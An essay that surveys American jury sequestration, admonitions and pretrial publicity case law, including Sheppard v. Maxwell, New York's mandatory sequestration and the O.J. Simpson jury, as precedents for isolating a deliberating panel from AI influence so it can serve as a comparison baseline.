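# Jury sequestration and pretrial publicity research as precedents for shielding a deliberating panel from AI

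## Why juries are isolated, and what it would mean to isolate a panel from AI

A jury is made up of citizens who hear the evidence in a court case and decide the facts. In a criminal trial, they decide whether the prosecution has proved the defendant guilty. Jurors usually come from the area where the trial takes place, and have read the same news and heard the same gossip as their neighbours. Courts have therefore developed rules to make the verdict depend only on what happens in the courtroom. The strictest is sequestration, which means housing jurors together under supervision and restricting their access to news, the internet and outside contact, either for the whole trial or only during deliberations.

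These rules, most of them American in the form described here, are also the nearest precedent for the newer task of keeping a group of people away from AI while they think through a question. The purpose is to compare their conclusions with those of people who had AI's help.

### How a trial controls what jurors know

Control begins before the jury is chosen, at a stage called voir dire. The judge, sometimes joined by the lawyers, questions prospective jurors under oath to remove those who cannot be impartial. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Handbook for Trial Jurors Serving in the United States District Courts* lists the usual subjects: ties to the parties, lawyers or witnesses, knowledge of the case, and any prejudice that might sway a verdict. Lawyers may challenge any number of people "for cause", giving a reason that the judge accepts or rejects. Each side also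 has a limited number of peremptory challenges, for which it need not give a reason.

The jurors who remain swear to decide the case on the law and the evidence. The evidence consists of the witnesses' testimony and the exhibits that the judge has admitted. It does not include the lawyers' opening and closing speeches or the fact that somebody brought the case. When the lawyers dispute whether the jury may hear something, the judge may send the jurors out of the room while they argue. By design, a jury can therefore know less about a notorious case than a diligent newspaper reader does.

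Outside the courtroom, judges rely on the admonition, an instruction to avoid or disregard information from outside the trial. The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model text for federal judges in the western states, forbids jurors to follow news of the case, consult dictionaries or other reference works, search the internet, visit places mentioned in testimony, or discuss the case with anyone, including family. Judges repeat the warning often. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020) includes a version for federal courts to use during voir dire, before jurors are chosen. The Ninth Circuit's *Cautionary Instructions* includes another for the end of each day, when jurors go home to their televisions and phones. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025), an instruction for civil trials, applies the restrictions day and night until the judge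 discharges the jury.

Courts give jurors two main reasons for these restrictions. The first is reliability. Witnesses take an oath and the trial process tests their accuracy, but nobody has tested what a juror finds online, which may be wrong, incomplete or misleading. The second is fairness between the parties. The Ninth Circuit's *Consideration of Evidence* (2020), a reminder that judges give before deliberation in criminal trials, ties the restrictions to a trial based on evidence that each party has had an opportunity to address. On that reasoning, even a true fact from the internet breaks the rule, because the party it hurts had no chance to answer it. The Administrative Office adds that a juror may find it hard to keep court testimony and outside reports separate. Courts still read jurors Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's statement of the principle, that verdicts should be determined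 by evidence and argument in open court, "not by any outside influence, whether of private talk or public print."

Jurors may still use what they already know. The Administrative Office expects them to use all their experience, common sense and common knowledge, and bars only private sources of information. The New Mexico Supreme Court likewise tells jurors that they need not ignore their professional or educational background. A nurse on a jury may draw on her training, but she may not look up a drug that a witness mentioned.

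The last control is privacy. After the lawyers' closing arguments and the judge's instructions on the law, the jurors deliberate alone in a room. CALCRIM's *Cautionary Admonitions*, California's standard warnings for criminal juries, allows them to discuss the case only in that room and only when every juror is present. Courts differ on whether jurors may discuss the case earlier. Federal judges commonly forbid this until the end of the trial because they fear that jurors who voice a view will stick to it. In New Mexico, civil jurors may discuss the evidence during the trial if all of them are in the jury room and nobody tries to decide the outcome.

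### What a judge can do about heavy publicity

Voir dire and admonitions are routine, but some cases attract so much attention that a judge may doubt they will suffice. The usual reason is pretrial publicity, which is media coverage of a case before its trial. It can include material that the jury may never be allowed to hear in court, such as a confession that the judge later excludes.

In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the measures available for protecting a jury from publicity. A Nebraska judge had forbidden the press to report confessions and other strongly incriminating information about Simants, a man charged over a set of killings. The Court struck down the order because restraining the press in advance was an extraordinary step and nothing in the record showed that milder measures would have failed. It drew most of its list of those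 measures from *Sheppard v. Maxwell*, the 1966 decision that made that protection the trial judge's duty.

Two of them are ways to find jurors less affected by the coverage. A change of venue moves the trial to a place where fewer people have followed the case. In federal court, *Transfer for Trial* in the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the move if the defendant asks for it and the judge is satisfied that local prejudice rules out a fair trial. A continuance postpones the trial without moving it, in the hope that publicity will fade. The Court's list also included more searching questions at voir dire, to screen out people with fixed opinions about guilt, and emphatic instructions that jurors must decide only on the evidence presented in open court.

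The Court noted that sequestration is also always available. In *Jury Sequestration*, Jeff Welty, a professor of public law in North Carolina, describes the usual arrangement, in which jurors stay together, typically at a hotel, while court or security staff keep reporters and media reports away from them. Judges sequester jurors when they doubt that an admonition will be enough, since jurors in a famous trial may come across coverage by accident and reporters may seek them out. In partial sequestration, a milder form, the court keeps jurors together and supervised during the court day but lets them sleep at home. The Minneapolis court that tried the police officer Derek Chauvin in 2021 used partial sequestration during testimony and full sequestration during deliberations.

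### A panel that deliberates without AI

An AI-free panel is a group that deliberates without AI help, so that its conclusions can be compared with AI-assisted ones. It need not be a jury; its members might discuss a tax, a medical policy or a moral question.

The reason for wanting a panel isolated from AI starts with people's growing use of AI for advice. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, observes this growth in *AI for decision advice* and expects that people may have to rely on AI to keep up if technology speeds up. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should go well beyond taking advice and hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once developers have aligned and tested them.

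An AI's advice to a panel may be persuasive but wrong. Someone can check an answer in arithmetic, but many moral and political questions have no established answer to check against. Asking the panelists whether the advice was good does not help much, because people misled by a persuasive argument also say it was good. A second panel that considers the same question without the AI provides a comparison. If the two panels reach different conclusions, the difference is worth investigating, but it does not show which panel was right, since the assisted panel may have learned something true from the AI.

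The closest published work, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), uses human deliberation as its yardstick in the same way. It starts from the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and had 4,088 people each chat with one of six AI models, either about a set of those proposals or, in a control group, about travel. They measured whether the AI conversations moved opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The method is appealing because people need to agree only that the poll is a legitimate way of changing opinions, not on which opinions are correct. Hewitt and colleagues caution that a matching shift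 would not show that the AI had changed minds by the same means.

Three of those four polls took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their participants could not have consulted it. Participants in a new poll could. The method still needs new polls, and in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, its creators, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, call for a continual supply to compare models against. If the human baseline is to stay free of chatbots, someone will have to deliberately keep participants from using them.

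Experimenters already withhold AI from some participants on a small scale. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes 391 small-group discussions in which some participants first reflected on the topic with a chatbot, others reflected unaided, and others did not reflect beforehand. Withholding a chatbot for one stage of an experiment is fairly easy, but it is much harder to say that people are free of AI's influence when they have lived with it for years and will deliberate for days.

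Isolating a panel from AI is difficult partly because there is so much to keep out. AI-shaped information is anything a person reads or hears that an AI system wrote, selected, summarised or suggested. It includes a chatbot's answer, the summary at the top of a search page, an article that a journalist drafted with AI, and an opinion that a relative got from a chatbot. Jurors who see a headline about their trial generally know what they have seen, but much AI-shaped information carries no label, so a panel member could take in a good deal of it without realising it.

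### Three routes for outside influence

Outside influence can reach members of a jury or panel in three ways: they may be exposed to it before selection, seek out information during service, or pick it up from fellow members. Legal safeguards do not protect equally against all three.

*Exposure before selection* covers everything people have already heard or discussed about the matter when they arrive on the first day. In the Nebraska case, the events took place in a community of 850 people. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that rumours would have spread there by word of mouth even without newspaper coverage, and might have done more damage than accurate reporting. Any juror from that town would have arrived with a version of the story. The AI counterpart is a panel member who discussed the question with a chatbot months before being invited and now holds the resulting view as their own. Such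 panel members will not be rare. According to the National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), half of Americans reported in 2026 that they had used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

Voir dire, change of venue and continuance all address jurors' exposure to publicity before the trial. Voir dire tries to identify people whom that exposure has biased, a change of venue looks for a population with less of it, and a continuance gives its effect time to fade. An admonition can also ask jurors to set aside what they already know. Sequestration can't prevent this earlier exposure because, in the Court's words, it "insulates jurors only after they are sworn". The Court did suggest that sequestration makes the effect of earlier publicity more likely to dissipate and impresses on jurors the seriousness of their oath. But that is a hope about what jurors will do with information they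 already have.

*Information sought during service* is what members look up for themselves after they have been chosen. In *State v. Boling*, a manslaughter case in Washington State, the medical examiner testified that a blow to the head had caused a fatal brain injury. A juror went online and researched alcohol poisoning as a cause of death. The trial judge ordered a new trial, and the appeals court upheld the order. The judge was concerned mainly that no one could rule out that the research had changed a vote. The equivalent on a panel is a member who goes home after the first day and asks a chatbot to explain a term in the briefing papers, or which side has the better case. Courts have begun to address chatbot use by jurors too, and New Mexico's jury instruction now lists ChatGPT among the things jurors may not use.

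The admonition is the ordinary safeguard against jurors seeking out information, and it depends on their obedience. Sequestration depends on obedience much less, because it takes away jurors' phones and the opportunity to look. Partial sequestration does this only during the court day and relies on jurors to obey in the evenings. The same measures also have to deal with information jurors don't seek, such as a news bulletin in a café or a stranger's opinion. Courts therefore also require jurors to report anything they overhear, and New Mexico asks them to keep wearing their badges around the courthouse so that people know not to talk in front of them.

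*Influence passed on by fellow members* requires only one person to have consulted an outside source. *Jury Instructions for the Modern Age*, a law-journal survey, describes a criminal trial in which jurors were deliberating over a charge that a pastor had sexually assaulted a teenage girl in his congregation. Despite repeated warnings, one juror had looked up a legal term on Wikipedia and handed out the results to the others. The jurors reported it and the judge declared a mistrial, which ends a trial without a verdict. Influence from AI may be harder to spot. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn that participants in citizens' assemblies could present AI-drafted contributions as their own. The other members would then take these for the participant's considered opinion and have no reason to report them.

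Rules about conduct inside the jury room are the main defence against jurors passing outside information or opinions to one another. The Administrative Office instructs a juror who has learned some outside fact about the case to tell the court and not to mention it to the other jurors, and it requires jurors to report one another's improper behaviour. Voir dire and the admonition help indirectly, by reducing the number of jurors with something to pass on. Sequestration does the same, but only for material that would have reached jurors after they were sworn. It also keeps the jurors together, so a juror who arrives with a firm opinion from the newspapers, or a panel member with one from a chatbot, spends the whole isolation with the people most likely to be influenced by it.

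## Sheppard v. Maxwell: the duty to protect a jury from publicity

American judges' duty to protect a jury from publicity comes largely from the prosecution of Sam Sheppard, a surgeon who lived near Cleveland, Ohio. Early on 4 July 1954, someone beat his pregnant wife, Marilyn, to death in their bedroom. Sheppard told officials that he was asleep on a couch downstairs when he heard her cry out, and that he twice lost consciousness while struggling with an intruder. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder that December, and he received a life sentence. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction in an opinion by Justice Tom Clark, which FindLaw reproduces. The justices considered only whether Sheppard had received a fair trial, not whether he had killed his wife.

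### The trial in Cleveland

When the Cleveland Press ran a front-page editorial demanding an inquest, the coroner called one the same day. He held it in a school gymnasium, with live microphones and several hundred spectators, some of whom cheered when he had Sheppard's lawyer thrown out. On 30 July the Press asked on its front page why Sheppard wasn't in jail, and the police arrested him that night. Famous Trials, a website of trial documents, reproduces the 1964 ruling in which federal Chief Judge Weinman quoted these editorials at length. He concluded that all three Cleveland newspapers had repeatedly tried to persuade their readers that Sheppard was guilty.

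Twenty-five days before the trial, all three Cleveland papers published the names and addresses of the 75 prospective jurors. All 75 then received letters and telephone calls about the case, some anonymous and some from friends. At voir dire, all but one of the jurors eventually chosen said they had read about the case in the papers or heard broadcasts about it, but that it would not influence them. The trial judge, Judge Blythin, had waited to see whether he could seat a jury before deciding whether to move or postpone the trial. After hearing those answers, he refused to do either.

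The trial opened on 18 October and lasted about two months, and the jurors went home every night. Blythin asked them not to follow the coverage, but the Supreme Court later found his directions inadequate. Current model instructions, such as the Ninth Circuit's *1.16 Publicity During Trial*, forbid jurors to follow coverage of the case. At least seven of Sheppard's twelve jurors had a Cleveland newspaper delivered at home, and nobody asked the other five. The papers ran pictures of the jury more than 40 times during the trial. Weinman thought one purpose was to get jurors to look for their own photographs and so see the rest of the coverage.

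Much of the material in that coverage never came from a witness. In November the Press promised a "bombshell witness" and reported that Marilyn Sheppard had called her husband a Jekyll and Hyde, but the witness never testified to this. One front page carried a photograph of her bloodstained pillow, altered to emphasize the supposed imprint of a surgical instrument. In the trial's seventh week the broadcaster Walter Winchell reported that a woman under arrest in New York claimed to have had Sheppard's child. Two jurors admitted in open court that they had heard this. Blythin asked each whether it would affect their judgment and accepted their answers that it would not. This was the only time he questioned the jurors about publicity. When an earlier broadcast likened Sheppard to a perjurer, he refused to ask the jurors who had heard it, because he thought asking every morning would amount to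 suspecting them.

The court sequestered the jurors only when they began to deliberate, on 17 December. They stayed at a downtown hotel in the charge of two bailiffs, one of whom had the hotel disconnect the telephones in the jurors' rooms. But the bailiffs let jurors call home from the bailiffs' own rooms, without asking Blythin for permission. The jurors placed the calls themselves, nobody recorded who called whom, and the bailiff sitting beside the telephone could hear only the juror's side of the conversation. The day before the verdict, the jurors also posed in two groups for newspaper photographers.

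Courts disagreed about how much the calls mattered. The Ohio Supreme Court, which upheld the conviction in 1956, reasoned that jurors would be calmer and more conscientious after hearing that their families were well, and it refused to presume harm without evidence. Weinman instead presumed harm, following *Mattox v. United States*, an 1892 decision under which private conversations between jurors and outsiders invalidate a verdict unless someone shows they were harmless. Nobody could show that here, because nobody had monitored the other end of the calls. The Ohio court may well have been right about what the families said, but without a record no later court could check.

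### What the judge should have done

Weinman ordered Sheppard's release, an appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by eight votes to one. Clark's opinion, abridged in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's casebook *American Constitutionalism*, begins with the rule that a verdict must rest on evidence received in open court. It cites *Marshall v. United States* (1959), in which the Court reasoned that harmful information may do more damage when jurors get it from the news than when the prosecution presents it, because the courtroom's safeguards do not apply to newspapers.

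Clark found the trial unfair because of the combined effect of months of hostile stories and the conditions at the trial itself, where some 20 reporters sat within a few feet of the jury box, a radio station broadcast from the room next to the jury's, and jurors had to pass a crowd of photographers whenever they entered or left. He did not find that the pretrial coverage alone had made the trial unfair. Sheppard did not have to prove that the publicity had swayed a particular juror. A year earlier, in *Estes v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court had held that a procedure can be unfair if it will probably cause prejudice, even when nobody can isolate the prejudice itself. Clark thought Sheppard's case was worse than Estes's, because Estes had obtained a change of venue and his jurors had seen none of the television broadcasts from the courtroom.

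In Clark's view, Blythin made his failure to protect the trial worse by insisting that neither he nor anyone else could restrict the news. Whatever the limits on restraining the press, he controlled the courthouse and had authority over the lawyers, witnesses and jurors. Clark said Blythin should have limited the number of reporters and kept them out of the area reserved for the lawyers. He should have insulated the witnesses, who could read one another's testimony word for word in the papers. He could have forbidden lawyers, parties, witnesses and court officials to make prejudicial statements outside court, such as opinions on guilt or the news that Sheppard had refused a lie detector test. He could also have asked the city and county to regulate what their employees told reporters.

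Clark wrote that if pretrial coverage is reasonably likely to prevent a fair trial, the judge should postpone the trial or change its venue. He added that Blythin should have raised sequestration with the lawyers without waiting for them to ask. If publicity during a trial threatens its fairness, the court should order a new one, but Clark considered reversal a palliative and wanted judges to prevent the harm at the start.

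The people who guard a sequestered jury can themselves prejudice it. Clark cited *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965), in which two deputy sheriffs who looked after the jury were also key witnesses. The Court had found their constant contact with the jurors extremely prejudicial, even if they never discussed the case with them.

Many of the measures on Clark's list stop information at its source. This was feasible because much of the damaging material came from police officers, prosecutors and witnesses, whom a judge can order not to release it. The organizers of an AI-free panel would have no such authority over the companies and websites that supply AI-shaped information.

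### Impartial, not ignorant

The Court could fault Blythin without expecting him to find twelve people who had never heard of Sheppard, because American law does not require that. When Chief Justice John Marshall presided over the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr, a former vice-president, he judged jurors by how they would treat new evidence rather than by how much they had already heard. He ruled that "light impressions" of the case, which would probably yield to the testimony, did not disqualify a juror, but that "strong and deep impressions" did, because they would close the juror's mind to testimony on the other side.

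Clark quoted this passage in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) and added a practical reason. News travelled so widely that nearly all the people best qualified to serve would have some impression of an important case. Requiring complete ignorance would be impractical because jurors could not meet that standard, and on Clark's reasoning it would also turn away the better jurors. A juror need only be able to "lay aside his impression or opinion" and decide on the evidence.

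The Court then found that Irvin's jury did not meet even this standard. Leslie Irvin was charged with one of six murders around Evansville, Indiana, and the prosecutor and police had announced that he had confessed to all six. The trial judge moved the case, but only to the next county, a rural one with about 30,000 people. Irvin's lawyers said the newspapers carrying the story reached about 95% of homes there. Of the 430 people called for jury duty, the judge excused 268 because they had fixed opinions about Irvin's guilt. Eight of the twelve jurors who served admitted they thought he was guilty, though each promised to be impartial. The justices gave those promises little weight and set the conviction aside.

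Irvin had shown actual prejudice. A defendant who claims this points to evidence, usually answers at voir dire, that specific jurors were biased. A court that presumes prejudice needs no evidence about individual jurors. It infers from the publicity and its setting that a jury drawn from that community could not be fair, and it disregards what the jurors say about themselves.

The presumption of prejudice is modeled on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963). After a bank robbery and killing in Lake Charles, Louisiana, the sheriff questioned Wilbert Rideau in jail, on film and without a lawyer, and Rideau admitted the crimes. A local station broadcast the 20-minute film on three successive days, to estimated audiences of 24,000, 53,000 and 29,000 in a parish of about 150,000 people. The Court reversed the conviction without examining the voir dire. The majority reasoned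 that the film had been Rideau's real trial for the people who watched it, and that any later proceedings in the parish could only be a formality.

Clark dissented, noting that only three of the twelve jurors had seen the film, almost two months before the trial, and that all three had said they could lay aside any opinion. He argued that nobody had shown a link between the broadcasts and the verdict, and wrote that it was impossible to require a jury to be a completely sterilised laboratory. Three years later, in *Sheppard*, he too reversed a conviction without proof that publicity had changed a juror's mind. But he had more evidence in that case, since the disorder had continued through the trial and at least two jurors had admitted hearing an inflammatory story.

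Later decisions limited the presumption. In *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it does not arise merely because jurors have seen news of the crime or know of the defendant's past convictions. The Court also said the trials in *Irvin*, *Rideau*, *Estes* and *Sheppard* took place in an atmosphere "utterly corrupted by press coverage".

In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved the presumption of prejudice for extreme cases. Jeffrey Skilling had been chief executive of Enron, a Houston company whose collapse left thousands of employees without their jobs and savings. An appeals court had presumed prejudice but found that careful voir dire rebutted the presumption. The Supreme Court held that no presumption arose, for four reasons. Houston was the country's fourth most populous city, so twelve impartial people should not have been hard to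 find. The coverage was unkind, but it included nothing like a filmed confession. More than four years had passed between Enron's bankruptcy and the trial. Finally, the jury had acquitted Skilling of nine charges while convicting him of 19.

The majority found no actual prejudice either. It relied on a 77-question form that the trial judge had sent to 400 people, on individual questioning of those who remained, and on the deference *Mu'Min v. Virginia* gives a judge who knows the local coverage. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a partial dissent joined by two other justices, according to SCOTUSblog's *Skilling v. United States*. The Daily Signal reports that the dissenters pointed to the two-thirds of prospective jurors who had described Skilling in terms such as "a crook" and "guilty as sin". In *Skilling v. United States*, Alito (2010) took a narrower view than the majority, arguing that the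 Constitution's demand for an impartial jury is met as long as no biased juror actually sits. On that view, courts would seem to have very little reason to presume prejudice.

### Can jurors set aside what they know?

This standard assumes that people who have heard something about a case can decide it as if they had not, and can tell in advance whether they will manage to. In upholding Sheppard's conviction, the Ohio Supreme Court argued that courts must have faith in the inherent honesty of citizens, but an honest juror can promise impartiality and be wrong.

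Judges have acknowledged that jurors may be unable to set aside what they have heard. After stating the rule in *Irvin*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that an opinion once formed "unconsciously fights detachment from the mental processes of the average man". It also suspected that people declare themselves impartial partly because they have to answer in front of others. One of Irvin's jurors said, "You can't forget what you hear and see." In the ruling on Famous Trials, Weinman quoted a 1952 decision in which an appeals court doubted whether the average juror understands his own mind well enough to shut out such influence. He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who had called it a fiction that jury instructions can overcome prejudice.

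Skilling's nine acquittals are the best evidence in these cases that publicity did not bias a jury. Jurors bent on punishing Enron's chief executive would presumably have convicted him of everything. Yet a biased jury might still acquit on the weakest charges, and nobody knows what a jury from another city would have done with the other 19. Sheppard's retrial is no more conclusive. *Balancing Freedom of the Press and the Rights of the Accused* notes that Ohio tried him again and the second jury acquitted him. Better protection from publicity may have contributed, but twelve years had passed since the first trial, and the evidence and lawyers may also have differed.

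During voir dire, only 14 of the people examined for Sheppard's jury, about one in five, admitted to a firm opinion about his guilt, compared with about three in five in *Irvin*. The Ohio Supreme Court took the low figure as a sign that fair jurors were available. Weinman knew the same figure but disregarded the jurors' assurances because the coverage had been so extreme. The answers could support both conclusions because they recorded only what jurors believed, or were willing to say, about themselves.

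The assumption is easier to defend as a working rule for courts. A judge has to seat somebody, and in a famous case the alternative is to exclude nearly everyone who follows the news. Accepting jurors' assurances except in extreme circumstances allows trials to go ahead. But jurors in less extreme cases may not succeed in ignoring what they have heard, and the courts did not measure whether they do in any of these decisions. This matters for an AI-free panel because a verdict can be fair enough to stand even if earlier news shifted it a little, but a similar shift could spoil a comparison between people who had AI's help and people who supposedly did not.

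### Isolation after exposure

The Cleveland court sequestered its jury 166 days after the killing and kept it isolated for less than five days. Sequestration could shield the jurors only from coverage during those days, and their telephone calls made even that protection unreliable.

Sequestering the jurors from the day they took their oath would have shielded them from Winchell's broadcast and the Jekyll and Hyde story. News during a trial may be more harmful than news before it. In *United States v. Williams* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court reasoned that jurors are more likely to remember what they hear during a trial, and may be more inclined to seek out news once they are personally involved. This is a judge's reasoning rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with *Sheppard*, where the Court would not rest its decision on the pretrial coverage alone.

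Sequestering the jurors from the first day of the trial would still have been too late to shield them from the summer's editorials, the inquest and the calls from friends. Only moving or postponing the trial could have reduced the effect of those, and neither was certain to work. The Ohio Supreme Court said that syndicated columns and news agencies had made the case almost as well known in the rest of the country as in Cleveland. Clark wrote that a short postponement would at least have taken the trial past the November election, in which both Blythin and the chief prosecutor were candidates for judgeships.

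The organisers of an AI-free panel could easily repeat the Cleveland court's mistake of isolating jurors too late. If they send out briefing papers three weeks ahead but collect phones only on the morning discussion begins, members have three weeks to consult a chatbot and can still bring its answers into the room in their heads.

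## New York's mandatory sequestration and the O.J. Simpson jury: what isolation costs

Judges almost never sequester jurors from the first day of a trial, although doing so could protect them from more publicity. Isolation is expensive and hard on jurors, and it may affect their verdict. The best record of these problems comes from New York, which long required sequestration during deliberations, relaxed the rule in 1995 and then studied the results. In the extreme case, the jury in the O.J. Simpson murder trial spent almost nine months in a Los Angeles hotel.

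### New York's rule

Once a New York jury began to deliberate, court officers had to keep the jurors together until they reached a verdict, so a jury that had not finished by evening spent the night in a hotel. The rule lasted more than a century, according to *Jury Sequestration in New York* (Pilarczyk, 2016). *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), a report by the state's court system, describes New York as the only state to have required sequestration in every criminal case. But courts let jurors separate briefly for religious observance or a medical emergency, and from 1991, as *People v Taylor* recounts, they let defendants waive sequestration.

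New York State budgeted $4 million to sequester 1,400 juries in 1994, with more than 80% of the money going to New York City, according to the Vera Institute of Justice study *Five Years of Jury Reform* (Vitullo-Martin, Maxey and Cesarini, 2000). That is about $2,900 per jury. An often-quoted estimate is that 12,000 jurors a year were sent to hotels, but 1,400 juries of twelve would be nearly 17,000 people, so the number of jurors is best treated as approximate.

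In 1995 the legislature let judges relax the rule in less serious cases. After hearing from both sides, a judge could pause deliberations and send the jurors home for up to 24 hours, or for longer over a weekend or holiday. The judge had to warn them first, and they could not resume deliberating until all twelve were back. Sequestration remained mandatory for the most serious felonies, such as murder, and for serious violent ones, such as armed robbery. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues note that the court officers' union, whose members earned overtime by guarding sequestered juries, fiercely opposed the change.

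The law was temporary, and the legislature extended it twice. By the court system's count, it had spared more than 14,000 people a hotel stay and saved nearly $3.5 million by April 1999. In 2001 the legislature abolished compulsory sequestration. The judge now decides in every criminal case whether a deliberating jury may separate, as New York Courts explains to prospective jurors.

### What the New York study could detect

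The 1995 law also required the court administration to study its effects. The change created a natural experiment because judges began sending some deliberating juries home while others still went to hotels. Between July 1995 and February 1997, judges let juries go home in 688 cases. Only one mistrial resulted, and deliberation times did not differ appreciably.

Lippman's official summary in *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* reports savings of over $1.85 million, or about $2,700 for each of the 688 cases, which is close to the cost per jury in the 1994 budget. Security, mostly overtime, accounted for around $1.4 million of the savings, more than three times the $412,000 for lodging. Meals accounted for another $35,000. Lippman concluded that the experiment had succeeded and that the extra mistrials and costs opponents had predicted had not occurred.

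The study is good evidence that courts could send juries home without causing many mistrials, but much weaker evidence that jurors stayed free of outside influence. A judge declares a mistrial over outside influence only if someone discovers it. If a juror talked the case over with her husband, changed her mind and told nobody, the trial would have ended in an ordinary verdict and would not have shown up in the study as a failure.

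The separated juries were also not a random sample. The law excluded the most violent cases from the experiment, in which a defendant's associates might be most likely to approach a juror. In the others, judges could keep a jury together if they foresaw trouble. A low mistrial rate in cases that judges considered safe does not show what would have happened in a notorious murder trial.

Bronx judge Troy Webber faced the same difficulty in *People v. Pena* (2000), an armed robbery case in which sequestration was still compulsory. The jury had spent two nights in a hotel and declared itself "hopelessly deadlocked" on a Friday afternoon. The jurors could not deliberate again until Monday because one defendant's lawyer could not work that weekend due to a Jewish holiday. The usual hotels were full because the Yankees and the Mets were playing each other in the World Series. Webber sent the jurors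 home over the defendants' objections, after each juror had promised in open court to follow a list of restrictions. On Monday, each assured Webber that they had done so.

The jury deliberated for two more days, convicted one defendant on all counts and acquitted the other on all counts. Webber took the length of those deliberations as a sign that nobody had influenced the jurors over the weekend. But a juror who had heard a relative's opinion that weekend could also have argued for two days. Webber also reasoned that jurors would need the same warnings at a hotel as at home, and that a court could trust them equally in either place. But jurors who want to break the rules have fewer chances to do so at a hotel.

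### The Simpson jury

Simpson, a former football star, stood trial for the murders of his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. Judge Lance Ito sequestered the jury on 11 January 1995, and the jurors stayed in a downtown hotel until they acquitted Simpson on 3 October. Singleton, in *The Case, by the Numbers*, gives the length of sequestration as 266 days, which is right if the first and last days both count. The jury in the Charles Manson murder trial had spent 217 days in isolation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whose Trial Is It Anyway?*

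Sheriff's deputies controlled most of the jurors' daily lives. The news site Law & Crime reports that jurors could not lock their rooms or go for a walk alone, and that deputies listened to their phone calls. The jurors shared two television sets and could watch only court-approved films. A column in The Spokesman-Review quotes Willie Cravin, a juror whom Ito dismissed in June, as saying he had felt like a convict.

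Sequestering the jury had cost Los Angeles County $2.1 million by the end of July, according to *County's Costs in Simpson Trial Reach $7.1 Million, Official Says*, in the *Los Angeles Times*. Welty puts the eventual cost at nearly $3 million, or roughly $11,000 a day. As in New York, much of the money paid for guards. Deputies' salaries and benefits made up $629,259 of the $1.1 million the county had spent on the jury by the end of April, according to *Climbing Costs*, also in the *Times*.

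Ito began with twelve jurors and twelve alternates, and dismissed ten of the 24 between 18 January and 5 June. Famous Trials lists the reasons. Five left mainly because of something in their lives outside the hotel. One had the same doctor as Simpson, and another had not disclosed past experience of domestic violence. A sixth juror had lied about keeping information about the jury on his computer, and a seventh told Ito that she "couldn't take it anymore".

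Ito dismissed the other three after a quarrel. One juror accused Cravin of harassing her, and Ito dismissed them both, Cravin for intimidating other jurors. The accuser had also written a secret note on a newspaper, and Ito dismissed a third juror mainly for lying about having read the note. Living together for months probably made this quarrel worse, but sequestration does not explain all ten dismissals. By 5 June only two alternates remained, with four months still to go, so three more departures would have left fewer than twelve jurors.

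The jurors' best-known protest was about their guards. On 20 April Ito interviewed a juror who wanted to leave the panel, then reassigned three of the deputies guarding it. A juror he had dismissed earlier had complained about them. The Independent reported that the next morning 13 people on the panel at first refused to go to court and demanded that Ito come to the hotel. He refused, so they went to court. The Independent counted at least eleven wearing black, while a news report reproduced on Time.Graphics described four people dressed entirely in black and nine partly. By either count, most of the 18 people then left on the panel took part.

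The trial's 126 witnesses testified over 133 days, but the jury deliberated for less than four hours. Newton's *Simpson Not Guilty* reports one juror, Lionel Cryer, recalling that ten jurors favoured acquittal from the start. He said the other two changed their minds after the court read back the testimony of a limousine driver who had picked up Simpson on the night of the murders.

Cryer told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that sequestration had made him "stir-crazy", and a hospital treated him for high blood pressure during the trial. He also said the jurors were disappointed when Ito postponed reading the verdicts until the next day, which meant another night in the hotel. In the same article, Neil Vidmar, who studies juries at Duke University, said he did not see how the jurors could have evaluated both sides properly in so little time, and he treated this as a lesson about long sequestration.

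That explanation is plausible, but the first vote was already ten to two for acquittal, so only two jurors had to switch. The defence had spent months attacking the police evidence, and Newton reports that some of the jurors whom Ito dismissed early also doubted it. According to Law & Crime, one of the two jurors who first voted guilty had said during jury selection that she was once the lone holdout on another murder jury and had persuaded the others to change their minds. She may have given way this time because she was tired of the hotel or because she thought the others were right, and nobody can tell which from the length of the deliberations.

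### How isolation could change a decision

The New York study counted costs and mistrials, and the Simpson trial left a detailed record of jurors' departures and complaints. Neither shows whether isolation changes verdicts. Lawyers and researchers have suggested several ways it might, with better evidence for some than for others.

Long isolation is harder for some people than for others, so it can change who serves on a jury. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues found that women, disabled people and members of some religions were disproportionately likely to ask New York courts to excuse them from sequestration. Lippman credited the 1995 law with allowing people to serve who could not stay overnight for family or religious reasons. This is the best supported of the suggested effects, although neither source gives the number of people affected or shows that their absence changed any verdicts.

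The Simpson jury shows how hard it is to detect sequestration's effect on who serves in a single case. The original pool was 40% white and 28% black, according to UMKC School of Law's *The O. J. Simpson Trial*, but nine of the twelve jurors who reached the verdict were black and two were white. Sequestration may have contributed to that change, but so may the lawyers' challenges and the later dismissals. Ten of the twelve were women, although New York's experience with excusals would suggest fewer.

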